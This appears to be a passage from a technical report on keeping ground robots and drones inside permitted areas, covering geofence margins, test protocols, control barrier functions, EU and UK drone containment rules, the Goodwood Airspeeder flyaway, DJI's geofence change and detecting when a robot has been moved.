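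Choosing e requires care because data sheets often give a typical error rather than the largest one. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the robot is more than 5 cm closer to the boundary than estimated about 16% of the time, and more than 15 cm closer about 0.1% of the time. But errors from reflected signals do not follow a bell curve, and no reasonable multiple of 5 cm would have covered the 30 m error on the meadow.

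### The COVR test

The calculated margin is reliable only if somebody has entered the robot's dimensions and braking correctly. Testers can check this with the COVR protocol, in which they order the robot into a forbidden area. They mark the area with tape on the floor and place a small pole at its edge to align the robot's map with their measuring equipment. They then send the robot straight towards the area from far enough away for it to reach full speed. If the software allows it, they also choose a destination on the far side, so that the shortest route runs through the forbidden area.

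An overhead camera, a motion-tracking system, a light curtain or a laser scanner records whether the robot's footprint crosses the line. COVR sets a minimum sampling rate of 4v/d, where v is the robot's speed and d is the tolerated overshoot. A tracking system must be accurate to d/2, a distance the robot covers in d/(2v) seconds, and sampling theory calls for at least two readings in that time. In COVR's example, the robot covers this distance, 2.5 cm, about 44 times a second, so the minimum is 88 readings a second.

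Testers run each case at least three times, and the robot fails if it crosses the boundary even once. Three successes are weak evidence, because a robot that crosses in half of all attempts would still pass three runs one time in eight. To be 95% confident that a robot crosses in fewer than 1% of attempts, testers would need about 300 runs without a crossing.

The protocol is for level indoor floors that are not slippery. Its stated purpose is to check that the robot's footprint is set correctly, and it is good at detecting when someone has forgotten to add a cart to the software. It does not require testers to disturb the robot's position estimate, so a robot can pass and later cross the same line because that estimate is wrong.

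### Boundaries with a mathematical guarantee

Engineers can also prove, given certain assumptions, that a robot will stay inside its boundary. Reachability analysis, for example, calculates every state from which the robot can no longer avoid crossing. For a robot driving straight at a wall, with no delay and no steering, these are the states in which its distance to the wall is less than v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its maximum braking deceleration. A safety controller lets the ordinary software drive until the robot is about to enter this set, then takes over.

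The calculation becomes much harder for real vehicles. Yu and Scheidegger describe a car by seven numbers: two for its position and one each for heading, forward speed, sideways speed, rate of turn and steering angle. With 50 values for each, the software would have to check almost 800 billion combinations. Engineers therefore often do the calculation in advance for a simplified vehicle with fixed properties, and the result may be wrong when the road is wet or the load is heavier.

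A control barrier function keeps a robot inside its boundary by continuously limiting its motion. In its simplest form, it limits the robot's speed towards the boundary to a constant α times the remaining distance. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s from 1 m away and up to 0.5 m/s from half a metre. The permitted speed reaches zero at the boundary, so a robot that obeys the limit never crosses it.

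To follow the rule, the robot must also be able to decelerate at αv. With α = 1, that is 1 m/s² at 1 m/s and 2 m/s² at 2 m/s. A robot that can brake at only 1 m/s² and drives at 2 m/s needs α = 0.5, and must start to slow down 4 m from the boundary. If the designer sets α too high, the robot cannot brake hard enough and the guarantee fails.

Yu and Scheidegger developed a version for cars. Their software predicts the car's motion with a standard physical model corrected by a neural network, then looks for the smallest change to the steering and engine or brake commands that keeps the car inside its polygon. In a driving simulator, it performed much better than versions based on the physical model alone or on less structured neural networks, but they did not test it on a real car. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) uses a related method to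 guide a simulated ground robot across a walled area with obstacles while keeping it within its speed limits.

Yu and Scheidegger's software can steer as well as brake, and the better choice depends on the angle of approach. If a car travelling at speed v has tyres that allow an acceleration of up to a in any direction, stopping head-on takes a distance of v²/2a, while turning until the car is parallel to the boundary takes v²/a. At 10 m/s and 5 m/s², those distances are 10 m and 20 m. But if the car approaches at 30° to the boundary, braking brings it 5 m closer and turning only 2.7 m. Steering needs less room than braking at angles below about 53°, provided that nothing stands in the way.

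These guarantees hold only if the robot's model of its own motion is accurate enough and its position estimate is correct. With a position error of 30 m, the robot would stay inside a boundary 30 m from the real one.

### When one position error defeats both

In most robots, the software that plans the route and the software that checks the boundary use the same position estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the robot heads for the wrong place and the boundary check does not detect the error. The check protects against planning mistakes, such as a destination in a forbidden area, but not against localisation mistakes.

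Suppose a robot loses track of its position once every 1,000 hours and heads across its boundary each time. A boundary check that relies on the same wrong position would stop none of these crossings. A separate detector that misses one crossing in 100 would reduce them to one every 100,000 hours. For a fleet of 100 robots that each work 5,000 hours a year, the detector would reduce crossings from 500 a year to five.

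The separate detector needs to fail for different reasons from the main one. The same tall building would affect two satellite receivers on one robot. A magnetic strip across a hospital doorway does not depend on the laser map, so it can stop a robot that has mistakenly located itself in another corridor. A robot could use its map for everyday navigation and rely on strips only at the few places where a crossing would be dangerous, such as stairs and exits, which costs far less than surrounding its whole area with them.

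Where nobody can install markers, the robot can compare two position estimates and stop if they disagree. If its satellite position jumps by 10 m in a second while its wheels have rolled only 1 m, at least one estimate is wrong. This check can also expose some manipulated satellite signals, which Yu and Scheidegger include among the causes of geofence violations, along with drifting position estimates and false commands. An attacker who shifted the position by only a few centimetres a second would be harder to catch, because wheel slip can cause differences of the same size.

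### Outdated maps and changes to zones

A robot that knows exactly where it is can still follow a boundary that is out of date. Builders may open a hole in a floor that the map shows as free. A technician may make a new map after a renovation and forget to transfer the forbidden zones, or transfer them slightly rotated. A rotation of 2° shifts a zone by 70 cm if the zone is 20 m from the centre of rotation.

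Cameras can help a robot detect restrictions that are visible on site but missing from its map. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes a robot that uses an AI model for images and text to look for several kinds of danger, including objects that mark prohibited space but would not physically stop the robot. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), a person told a small robot to avoid an area surrounded by caution tape. When the planner used the instruction, the robot detected the area and planned around it, but then hit other obstacles. When the researchers also gave the instruction to a safety controller, the robot stayed out of the taped area and reached its goal in 26 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for a robot that ignored the tape.

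Spoken and typed instructions add a source of error because software may misunderstand them. Chae and colleagues tested four small language models that turn typed orders into zones and destinations. Each model received 150 commands, and a separate program rejected results that were incomplete or contradictory. Of the results that passed, 2.1% to 15.7% were still wrong, depending on the model. An older keyword-based method produced 101 wrong results out of 145.

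Six of the language models' 40 wrong results left out a forbidden zone or a rule to avoid people that the operator had asked for. The checking program could not catch these omissions because an order is valid without the zone or rule. In this system, an ordinary zone lasts for only one mission, so it lapses if the operator forgets to repeat it. Permanent and timed zones stay in force.

A missing keep-out zone is particularly dangerous because nothing looks wrong until the robot enters the area the zone should have covered. A keep-in boundary is safer in this respect because the robot may go only where someone has permitted it, and it should refuse to move if it has no permitted area.

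Anyone who can change the zones can also remove them, by mistake or on purpose. The system of Chae and colleagues updates its zones through messages sent over ROS 2, a common software framework for robots. ROS 2 does not check who sent a message unless the owner turns on its security features. Chae and colleagues suggest showing operators the proposed zones next to their instruction, asking them to confirm critical changes, and checking whether they have the authority to change lasting restrictions. Adding a zone rarely endangers anyone, though it may block a delivery, so an owner could let any staff member close an area but require a supervisor's password to reopen it.

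## How are drones kept inside their approved airspace?

A drone can't stop at its boundary and wait for help, as a ground robot usually can, because a multirotor falls when its motors stop and a winged drone has to keep moving to stay in the air. Its airspace also can't be fenced, and it may come down on people not involved in the flight. Aviation authorities have therefore written the most explicit containment rules for any kind of robot, including how often a drone may leave its area.

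EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) starts from a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, so that drones endanger bystanders no more than crewed aircraft do. For mid-air collisions, the target is fewer than one per ten million flight hours where pilots mostly watch for other aircraft themselves, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

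*Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), an accident report by the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch, cites a survey in which 26% of drone owners had lost one, about half of them because of a flat battery, poor signal or technical failure. The report applies these shares to the UK's 106,000 registered operators and estimates that at least 13,800 drones had crashed or landed out of control. The estimate assumes the survey was representative, and many of those drones probably came down close to their owners.

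### Nested volumes

SORA, the risk assessment method behind the drone table earlier, divides the space around a flight into zones. JARUS defines them as follows, from the inside outwards:

- The flight geography is where the drone flies normally. It must include some room for navigation errors, map errors and delays.
- The contingency volume surrounds the flight geography. A drone that enters it is in an abnormal situation, and the crew or the autopilot must bring it back. The flight geography and the contingency volume together make up the operational volume.
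- The ground risk buffer is a strip of ground around the operational volume. If the drone leaves the operational volume, its flight must end at once, and it should come down in this strip.
- The adjacent area is the land beyond the buffer, where the drone could crash after a flyaway. The operator may not plan any flights there.

The contingency volume has to be wide enough for the drone to turn back or stop. A multirotor flying at 15 m/s, with a reaction time of one second and braking of 4 m/s², needs 43 m to stop. If the contingency volume is only 30 m wide, the drone will leave it even when everything is working correctly.

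The simplest rule for the buffer is to make it as wide as the operational volume is high. Without air resistance, a drone that loses power at height h and speed v would land v√(2h/g) further on, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A fall from 120 m would take 4.9 seconds. At 15 m/s the drone would land 74 m away, inside a 120 m buffer, but at 30 m/s it would land 148 m away, outside the buffer.

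The CAA's *Containment requirements*, the British version of these rules, warns that the simple rule may not be enough for winged drones, which can glide, or drones with parachutes, which drift with the wind. A parachute descending at 5 m/s takes 24 seconds to come down from 120 m, and an 8 m/s wind carries it 192 m in that time. Multirotor operators, however, may use a narrower buffer if they can show by calculation that the drone would fall inside it.

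### From top speed to containment level

The adjacent area extends as far beyond the operational volume as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. The minimum applies to drones slower than about 28 m/s, and the maximum to those faster than 194 m/s.

JARUS gives the example of a 2.5 m drone with a top speed of 30 m/s, which can fly 5.4 km in 180 seconds. Even around a very small operational volume, a ring of that width covers about 92 km². The land is mostly rural and suburban, with an average of 1,000 to 4,000 people per km², so between 90,000 and 370,000 people live in that area. The operator uses the average density because nobody can predict which way a stray drone will go.

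The next input is the flight's SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level), a scale from I to VI. It combines the risks on the ground and in the air and sets how confident the authority must be that the drone will stay under control. The example flight is SAIL III, buildings shelter people from a drone of this size, and no large crowd gathers outdoors within 1 km. JARUS therefore requires only low containment, the least strict of three levels. The operator must then fly only where the average population density around the flight is below 50,000 people per km² and no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within 1 km. An open-air concert for 60,000 people within that distance would raise the requirement to medium.

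The next table shows how the level depends on the drone and the SAIL when the adjacent area has under 5,000 people per km² and no crowd of that size. "Outside" means the operator cannot use SORA and has to move the flight, raise its SAIL or have the drone certified like a crewed aircraft.

| Largest size and top speed | SAIL I–II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V | SAIL VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
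| 1 m, 25 m/s | low | low | low | low | low |
| 3 m, 35 m/s, people sheltered | low | low | low | low | low |
| 3 m, 35 m/s, people not sheltered | medium | low | low | low | low |
| 8 m, 75 m/s | high | medium | low | low | low |
| 20 m, 120 m/s | outside | outside | medium | low | low |
| 40 m, 200 m/s | outside | outside | outside | medium | low |

The containment requirement falls as the SAIL rises. A SAIL VI operator has already had to prove that the drone very rarely goes out of control, so there are fewer flyaways to contain. Drones under 250 g need only low containment wherever they fly.

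The three-minute rule is a convention, and a flyaway can last much longer. In May 2020 an experimental 25 kg drone flew away in Latvia with enough fuel for 90 hours at about 70 km/h, or about 6,300 km. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport, and searchers found the drone in a tree 13 days after its last confirmed position, according to the AAIB. At 70 km/h the drone would cover only 3.5 km in three minutes, so SORA would have required its operator to assess the area no further than 5 km away.

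### Low, medium and high containment

British and EU rules set almost the same technical requirements for the three levels.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of leaving the operational volume, per flight hour | below 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 10,000 |
| If the drone leaves | the flight must end immediately | as low | as low |
| Width of the buffer | normally at least the maximum height | must also allow for likely failures, weather and how the drone behaves once containment activates | as medium |
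| Leaving the buffer | no separate rule | no single failure may cause it | as medium |

A hundred drones that each fly 500 hours a year could leave their operational volumes up to 50 times a year in total under the low and medium limit, and up to five times under the high one. At 50 exits a year, the fleet would meet the target of one death per million flight hours only if no more than one exit in 1,000 killed somebody, so nearly all exits would have to end in an empty buffer.

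Flight tests alone can hardly prove such low probabilities. To be 95% confident that a drone leaves its operational volume less than once in 1,000 hours, its maker would need about 3,000 flight hours without an exit. For once in 10,000 hours, the maker would need about 30,000, or almost three and a half years of non-stop flying. The rules therefore let applicants analyse the design instead. At the low and medium levels, they can show that no single failure likely to happen during the drone's life would take it out of the volume. At the high level, they also have to consider failures that would probably never happen to any one drone but would happen several times across all drones of that type.

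From the medium level upwards, a drone also needs something that still works when the main system has failed. The CAA accepts any of these:

- An independent flight termination system ends the flight when the drone leaves the operational volume, for example by cutting the motors.
- A second, independent flight controller brings the drone down in a controlled way.
- A tether keeps the drone from leaving the buffer.
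- A fail-safe health monitor reacts when a critical function, such as navigation, fails.

EASA gives the first three as examples but does not list health monitoring. Health monitoring is useful because a termination system that triggers when the drone crosses a boundary depends on position data. If the only satellite receiver freezes, the drone can cross the boundary without triggering termination, but a health monitor can respond to the frozen receiver itself.

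If a termination system fails one time in 100, the fleet's 50 exits a year would lead to one flyaway every two years. That holds only if the system fails independently of the autopilot. The CAA warns that lightning, ice, bird strikes, strong radio fields and other external hazards can disable supposedly separate systems at the same time. Applicants must show they have dealt with these hazards.

The EU has separate rules for tethers. The cable and its attachment points must withstand 1.5 times the greatest expected load, even in a failure, and the propellers must not be able to cut the cable. The operator also needs a procedure for inspecting the tether. A tether can satisfy even the high level, but it isn't useful for deliveries.

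EASA and the CAA differ more on evidence. At the low level, an EU operator can declare that the drone meets the requirements, while a British applicant has to submit evidence for the CAA to assess. At the high level, EU operators should use a drone whose containment EASA itself has verified.

### Limiting the speed of approach

Ideally, a drone never reaches the boundary at all. Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS*, describe a method developed at NASA and the National Institute of Aerospace that limits how fast a drone may approach its geofence. It uses much the same safety margin as a ground robot. The drone has to begin braking at a distance

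d = cΔ + 2σ + c²/2a

from the boundary, where c is its speed towards the boundary, Δ the time between position updates, σ the standard deviation of the position error and a the braking deceleration. With five updates a second, a standard deviation of 1 m and braking of 3 m/s², a drone approaching at 10 m/s needs 20.7 m. At 5 m/s it needs 7.2 m. Solved for speed, the same formula gives a limit of 6.4 m/s at a distance of 10 m, falling to zero at 2 m.

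The speed limit applies only to the part of the drone's velocity that points towards the boundary. A drone flying at 10 m/s at an angle of 30° to the boundary approaches it at 5 m/s, and a drone flying parallel to it doesn't approach it at all. The pilot can therefore inspect a long wall at full speed without triggering the limit.

A software filter between the pilot and the motors keeps the drone inside the airspace boundary. At every step, the filter predicts how the drone would move if the pilot's command stayed the same. If the predicted path crosses the boundary, the filter multiplies the command by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that keeps the drone inside. Because the factor applies to the whole command, it slows the drone's movement along the boundary as well as towards it.

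Balachandran and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated inspection of a building with a keep-out zone around it. They added random errors to the steering to imitate a human pilot. The drone entered the zone in several places without the filter, but flew around the building without entering it when the filter was on. The filter also kept the drone out of a second zone with a more awkward outline that bent inward.

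The simulated conditions were easy because the drone moved at no more than about 1.5 m/s, slow enough to brake within half a metre, and the filter's predictions did not account for wind or sensor errors. The researchers also used PVS, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that the speed limit keeps a drone away from a boundary segment when position updates are almost continuous and the position error is negligible.

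A winged drone can't brake to a halt, so Balachandran and colleagues replace the braking distance with the radius of the drone's tightest turn. At 20 m/s and a bank angle of 30°, that radius is about 71 m.

The filter is part of the drone's own control software, so it cannot help if that software crashes. NASA's Safeguard is a separate device for such cases. According to Balachandran and colleagues, it has its own sensors and computer and continuously checks for an imminent violation, using a model of how the drone would fall. The user can set it to terminate the flight or respond another way. A drone flying at 15 m/s, 60 m up, would travel another 52 m after losing power, so such a device has to cut the motors at least that far from any boundary the falling drone must not cross.

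### The flyaway at Goodwood

On 4 July 2019 the Australian company Alauda demonstrated a 95 kg racing drone, the Airspeeder Mk II, to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. A public event with 35,000 visitors was taking place about 2 km away. The drone had no satellite positioning, so it could not use a geofence or return automatically to its take-off point. Its only protection against a flyaway was a kill switch.

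The drone lost its radio link 65 seconds after take-off. Alauda had designed it to respond by levelling itself and keeping the motors at their last setting. It was climbing at the time, so it continued upwards at about 10 m/s. The pilot told a colleague to use the kill switch, which had no effect. The drone reached roughly 8,000 feet (2,400 m), where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then its battery ran down and it fell into a wheat field, 40 m from occupied houses and 700 m outside its permitted area. It hit the ground with 24,800 J of energy but injured nobody. The wind was light, and the AAIB considers it a significant possibility that a stronger wind would have carried the drone over Chichester, a city of 27,000 people.

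The AAIB could not establish exactly why the link failed, but thought the likely cause was either radio interference or a fault in the onboard controls. Its evidence also does not show why the kill switch failed. After the crash, investigators found that a relay and a battery lead had come off the switch's circuit board. Losing either would have disabled the switch, but they may have come off on impact. When investigators reattached them, the switch worked every time.

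The kill switch's design made a failure both likely and hard to notice. The switch had its own battery and radio frequency, so on paper it was independent of the flight controls. But it needed both power and a signal to stop the motors, so if it lost either, they kept running. It sent nothing back to the ground, so the crew could not tell during the flight whether it still worked. They had tested it before take-off but had not checked its radio reception across the display area. Its circuit was on a prototyping board with loose jumper wires, in the same box as the flight controller. Alauda had moved that box from another drone after a hard landing the day before, without inspecting it in detail.

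The safety area was also too small for the way the crew flew. At the permitted speed of 11 m/s and height of 20 m, the drone would have travelled 22 m horizontally while falling. The 45 m buffer towards the spectators therefore left 2.1 seconds for the pilot to notice a problem and shout, and for his colleague to type a command into a laptop. But the drone reached 25 m/s. At that speed it would have travelled 50 m while falling, so it could have overshot the buffer even if the kill switch had worked instantly.

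Alauda's safety assessment had rated loss of the radio link as potentially catastrophic but improbable, even before counting safeguards such as the kill switch. It did not cover what would happen if the switch failed too. The CAA knew the drone had little redundancy, but it approved the flights without inspecting the aircraft or meeting the company.

The AAIB made 15 recommendations, one to Alauda, one to EASA and the rest to the CAA. It recommended that Alauda design, build and test its aircraft to proper standards. It asked the CAA to set a minimum standard for drone safety systems, require radio surveys where those systems depend on a radio link, and give guidance on safety areas that allows for reaction times. It also recommended that the CAA examine an unfamiliar drone and watch a test flight before approving it, and that both authorities adopt design and reliability standards for any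 drone that can strike with more than 80 J of energy.

The ban on single failures in today's rules would not necessarily have prevented this accident. A kill switch that has stopped working unnoticed does no harm until the radio link also fails, and by then there are two failures. To catch the hidden fault, either the drone has to check the switch during flight or the switch has to end the flight when it loses power.

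### The danger of termination

The main objection to flight termination is that a drone falls when its motors are cut. The AAIB cites an estimate that a blunt 5 kg object, a typical mass for a small drone, can kill somebody after falling 3 m. The CAA calculated that the Airspeeder would hit the ground with 18,700 J of kinetic energy if it fell from 20 m. In July 2020 a drone filming a fire in Shetland stopped responding, fell from 150 feet (46 m) and reportedly just missed a paramedic.

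Alauda thought it better to keep a drone stable while the pilot tried to regain control than to let it drop, and its procedure called for people to move out of the way before anyone pressed the kill switch. The AAIB thought an automatic cut-off would have been safer, because the ground below the display was clear of people, while a large event and a town lay beyond it. It also argued that the power should have been cut if the switch itself failed, because a crash inside the cleared area was more acceptable than a flyaway.

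The AAIB's argument depends on the difference between the ground inside and outside the boundary. By EASA's figures, a 3 m drone that crashes at random in a suburb with 5,000 people per km² hits about 0.3 people on average. If it drops onto a cleared field, it hits nobody. But a delivery drone already over the suburb would hit about 0.3 people whether it is dropped at once or crashes later. Dropping it at once therefore does little for the people below, though it still protects other aircraft and any denser crowd nearby. JARUS likewise bases its containment levels on the difference in ground risk between the flight area and its surroundings.

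False alarms are another reason not to terminate a flight instantly. If nine out of ten radio dropouts end within a second, a drone that cuts its motors immediately will crash ten times as often as one that waits a second. How long it can safely wait depends on the size of the buffer. At Goodwood, a drone flying at the permitted speed would cross the buffer in 2.1 seconds, which is too short for three steps that depend on people but long enough for an onboard timer.

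Other ways of ending a flight are gentler but depend on more equipment working. Under a parachute that slows it to 5 m/s, the Airspeeder would have landed with about 1,200 J of energy, a fifteenth of that in a free fall but still enough to kill. An automatic return to the take-off point avoids a crash if the navigation works. In one case the AAIB investigated, a DJI Matrice 600 had a compass and satellite positioning error and switched to manual flight. By the time the pilot realised that it was not responding to the return command, the drone was out of sight, and it drifted until it hit the roof of a house. It therefore makes sense to try a return or a controlled landing first, if the drone has enough room left, and to terminate the flight only if those fail.

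### Manufacturers' geofences

Many drone owners never do a SORA assessment, because small drones on simple flights don't need one. For years, the main technical barrier keeping these drones away from airports was a geofence that the manufacturer installed. The most important geofence was the one made by the Chinese company DJI. Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes an estimate that DJI has about 90% of the world's consumer market. As Fortune (2015) explained, the drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones and would not take off in or enter them. The zones typically covered airports, military bases, prisons and nuclear power plants. Owners with a verified account could unlock some zones for a legitimate job.

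DJI has since replaced these blocks with warnings. Redmond Pie reports that it did so in the EU in 2024. DJI made the same change in the United States on 13 January 2025 and switched to maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) there, according to DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025). On 17 November 2025, it began extending the change to the rest of the world, with agricultural drones to follow from December (DroneDJ, 2025). The service for unlocking zones would no longer be needed and was to close by early 2026.

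EASA uses "geo-fencing" for a function that keeps a drone out of an area, "geo-caging" for one that keeps it inside an area, and "geo-awareness" for one that only warns the pilot. DJI has moved from geo-fencing to geo-awareness, replacing a protective device with information for the user, which is lower in the ranking of safety measures.

DJI argues in *Get The Facts* that its geofence was always meant to educate pilots, not to enforce the law, and that the change gives control back to operators. Under FAA rules, the operator bears final responsibility anyway. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, says authorities now have better means of enforcement. He points to Remote ID, introduced after the geofence, through which drones broadcast their identity and position. The change also helps fire brigades and surveyors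 with permission to fly near an airport, who no longer have to ask a manufacturer to unlock the drone. Digital Camera World notes that DJI chose official FAA data to avoid confusion.

Critics reply that a pilot can ignore a warning. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) makes this point and mentions an unauthorised DJI drone that had just collided with a firefighting aircraft. The collision happened too close to the change to be much evidence of its effect, but it shows that some pilots fly where they shouldn't. Remote ID can help the police find such a pilot afterwards, but it does not stop the drone.

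The old geofence was most useful against careless or uninformed owners. It did little against a flyaway because it relied on the drone's own GPS and flight controls, and a single failure in either could defeat it. For that reason, it would not have met SORA's medium level. But for a hobbyist who doesn't know there is an airport nearby, a drone that won't take off is a much stronger safeguard than a message on a screen. Because DJI made the change at different times in different regions, aviation authorities could compare airspace violations before and after each date to find out how many flights the blocks had prevented.

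## How can a robot tell that it has been moved?

Picking a robot up makes its position estimate wrong. If a technician carries a hospital robot from the fourth floor to the second, it will still check its position against the fourth floor's zones. A robot can detect the move with sensors that respond to being handled, or by comparing its surroundings with its map afterwards.

### Switches, motion sensors and impossible jumps

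The simplest detector is a switch that trips when a sprung wheel loses contact with the floor and drops. iRobot's *Hazards Detection* lists wheel-drop sensors on the Create 3, a small robot base for developers. According to iRobot's *ROS 2 APIs*, the base also publishes a "kidnap status" message so that other programs can respond when somebody picks it up. The lift and tilt sensors that stop a lawnmower's blades can also detect when the mower has been picked up.

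A wheel-drop switch misses any move in which the wheels keep touching something. A robot's weight still rests on its wheels when a porter rolls it onto a trolley, or when it is in a lift or a van. If somebody drags the robot with its wheels locked, the wheels stay on the floor and their sensors record no movement. Pushing a robot whose wheels turn freely is less of a problem, because the wheel sensors record the trip as long as they have power.

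A robot can detect some of these cases by comparing several motion sensors. According to iRobot's *Odometry Estimation*, the Create 3 has wheel sensors, an optical sensor like the one in a computer mouse, and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and turning. If somebody drags the robot, the optical sensor measures movement over the floor while the wheel sensors read zero. If the robot is moved on a trolley, the optical sensor faces a surface that moves with the robot, so only the inertial unit responds.

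The inertial unit easily detects a rough move but can miss a gentle one. Lifting a robot by 1 m in one second takes an acceleration of about 4 m/s², far more than a delivery robot produces by driving. A porter wheeling the robot away on a trolley might accelerate at only 0.3 m/s². On a 1-in-12 ramp, gravity affects the sensor like a forward acceleration of 0.8 m/s², so a simple threshold high enough to ignore ramps also misses the trolley. Once the trolley rolls at a steady speed, there is no acceleration to measure. Corners are easier to detect, because a 90° turn while the robot's wheels are still means something else has turned it.

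Software can also check whether the robot could have driven the distance between two position readings in the time between them. A T3 hospital robot can move at most 7.6 cm in a tenth of a second. If each reading may be wrong by up to 5 cm, the robot could not have caused a jump of more than about 18 cm in that time by driving. This check needs a position source that does not depend on the wheels, such as radio beacons or satellites, because an estimate based only on the wheels does not jump when somebody carries the robot.

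A jump in the estimated position can also come from a bad measurement. *Split Covariance Intersection Filter Based Visual Localization With Accurate AprilTag Map* (2023) simulated this for a warehouse forklift by adding 1.5 m to a position measurement while the forklift was driving. The estimate became unreliable but soon recovered, because the software could restart from printed tags at known positions. Nobody had moved the forklift, so a jump alone shows that something is wrong but not that the robot has been moved.

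None of these sensors detects a move while the robot is switched off. The safest rule is to treat the position as unknown after every start until something confirms it. Contact with the charging station is good evidence, if nobody has moved the station too. A laser scan that fits the last saved position is weaker evidence, because it may fit another room as well.

### How a particle filter can stay in the wrong place

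If the robot has missed the move itself, it has to find the mismatch between its surroundings and its map. Many robots estimate their position with a particle filter, which keeps a large number of guesses at once. AMCL, the widely used map-matching program, is one. It works as follows:

1. The software starts with a set of guesses, called particles. Each is a possible position and heading on the map.
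2. When the robot moves, the software moves every particle by the same amount, plus a small random error to allow for slipping wheels.
3. It calculates how well the sensor readings would fit the map if the robot were at each particle, and gives the particle a weight to match.
4. It draws a new set of particles at random in proportion to the weights, so good guesses multiply and bad ones disappear. It then returns to the second step.

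Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar (2026), in *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments*, used 100 particles for a small drone with four distance sensors, which point forwards, backwards, left and right. For each particle, the software works out where on the map each measured distance would end. The particle keeps its full weight if all four distances end exactly at a wall. If one ends 30 cm from the nearest wall, the weight falls to 14% of its full value, and if all four do, it falls to about one three-thousandth. After a few updates, nearly all the particles therefore sit close together around the best-fitting position.

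This concentration makes the filter accurate in normal use but causes trouble when the drone is moved. If somebody carries the drone into the next room, all 100 particles are still in the old one. The random errors in the second step are too small to spread the particles through the wall. In Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar's settings, these errors move a particle by about 3 cm in one second.

The filter also discards information about how well the particles fit overall. Before drawing the new set, the software scales the weights so that they add up to 100%. Two particles with fits of 0.8 and 0.4 get weights of 67% and 33%, and so do two particles with fits of 0.002 and 0.001. The particles therefore stay in a tight cluster that looks like a reliable estimate even when they all fit badly.

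The spread of the particles is therefore a poor warning signal. In Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar's simulations with moving obstacles, the spread of the standard filter's particles indicated an error of 4 to 5 cm when the real error reached 12 cm.

### Two ways to detect the mismatch

One detector compares the robot's sensor readings with the readings expected at its estimated position. *SLAP* (Agha-mohammadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) describes one built for a small robot with a webcam in a university building. Printed tags on the walls each had a unique number and a known position. The software uses the robot's estimated position to predict the distance and direction of every visible tag, then finds the largest difference between prediction and measurement.

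A single bad reading should not set off the alarm, so the software smooths the differences over time and reports a displacement only if the smoothed value exceeds 1 m or 50°. Suppose each new reading counts for 20% of the smoothed value. One false reading that is 4 m out raises it to 0.8 m, which is below the threshold. If the next reading is also 4 m out, the value rises to 1.44 m and triggers the alarm. A steady difference of 1.2 m would take nine readings to trigger it. A robot shifted by 50 cm would normally never trigger it, although that distance can matter at the top of a staircase.

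After an alarm, the software assumes the robot could be almost anywhere on the map. The robot then turns on the spot or moves very slowly until it has seen enough tags. Agha-mohammadi and colleagues moved the robot twice in one run and three times in a longer one, while also closing doors and changing its destination. It recovered each time and reached its goals. They focused on how the robot plans a new route and did not measure how often the detector missed a move or raised a false alarm.

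The other detector belongs to the augmented particle filter. Before scaling the weights, the software calculates the average fit of all the particles. It keeps two running averages of this figure, w_fast, which follows recent readings, and w_slow, which changes only gradually. When w_fast falls below w_slow, the particles fit worse than they used to, and the software replaces some of them with particles at random places on the map. Their share is

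max(0, 1 − w_fast/w_slow)

If w_fast is 0.2 and w_slow is 0.8, the software places 75% of the particles at random. If one of them lands near the true position, its weight is far higher than the others', and the next rounds of resampling fill the set with copies of it. When the particles match the sensor readings well again, the share placed at random returns to zero.

Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar update their filter ten times a second. The newest reading counts for 90% of w_fast but only 0.1% of w_slow. If the average fit drops from 0.8 to 0.2, w_fast falls to 0.26 in one update while w_slow barely changes, and the rule would make two thirds of the particles random. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar cap the share at 30% so most particles still come from the previous set.

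The rule responds to a drop in the fit, so it gradually stops working if the fit stays poor. With these settings, the calculated share falls from 75% to 52% after 100 seconds and to 13% after five minutes, because w_slow falls to the same low level. The rule also fails to detect that somebody carried the robot while it was switched off, because both averages start from the first reading after power returns and are therefore equal even if the fit is terrible. A fixed minimum for the fit would detect both cases, but the designer would have to choose a value that suits every part of the building.

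People walking past can cause false alarms because they block the sensors, so the readings match the map less closely. In a simulated area of 10 by 10 m with moving obstacles, adding random particles increased the average error on a square route from 12 cm to 73 cm. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar solved this by first discarding any reading that does not match the map at the last estimated position. With both this filter and the random particles, the average error was 5 cm.

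Discarding readings creates a new problem because a displaced drone's readings do not match the map either. If the software discards all four, it cannot calculate the fit, so it adds no random particles. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar acknowledge that this can delay recovery, although it rarely happened in their experiments. They suggest counting the updates that discard every reading and accepting readings again after enough of them in a row. Time is a sensible way to tell a displaced drone from a passer-by, who usually moves on after a few seconds.

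### Tests of recovery

A robot must detect that it has been moved and then find its new position. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar tested both in a simulated office with two rooms. Two seconds into the flight, they moved the drone and gave the filter no information about the move. The augmented filter that discarded some readings recovered in 2.9 seconds, while the standard filter took 16.9. This was a single simulated case, and the drone always had its exact heading, which makes finding its position much easier. They also flew a real drone in an area of about 2 by 1.6 m, but those flights did not include a displacement.

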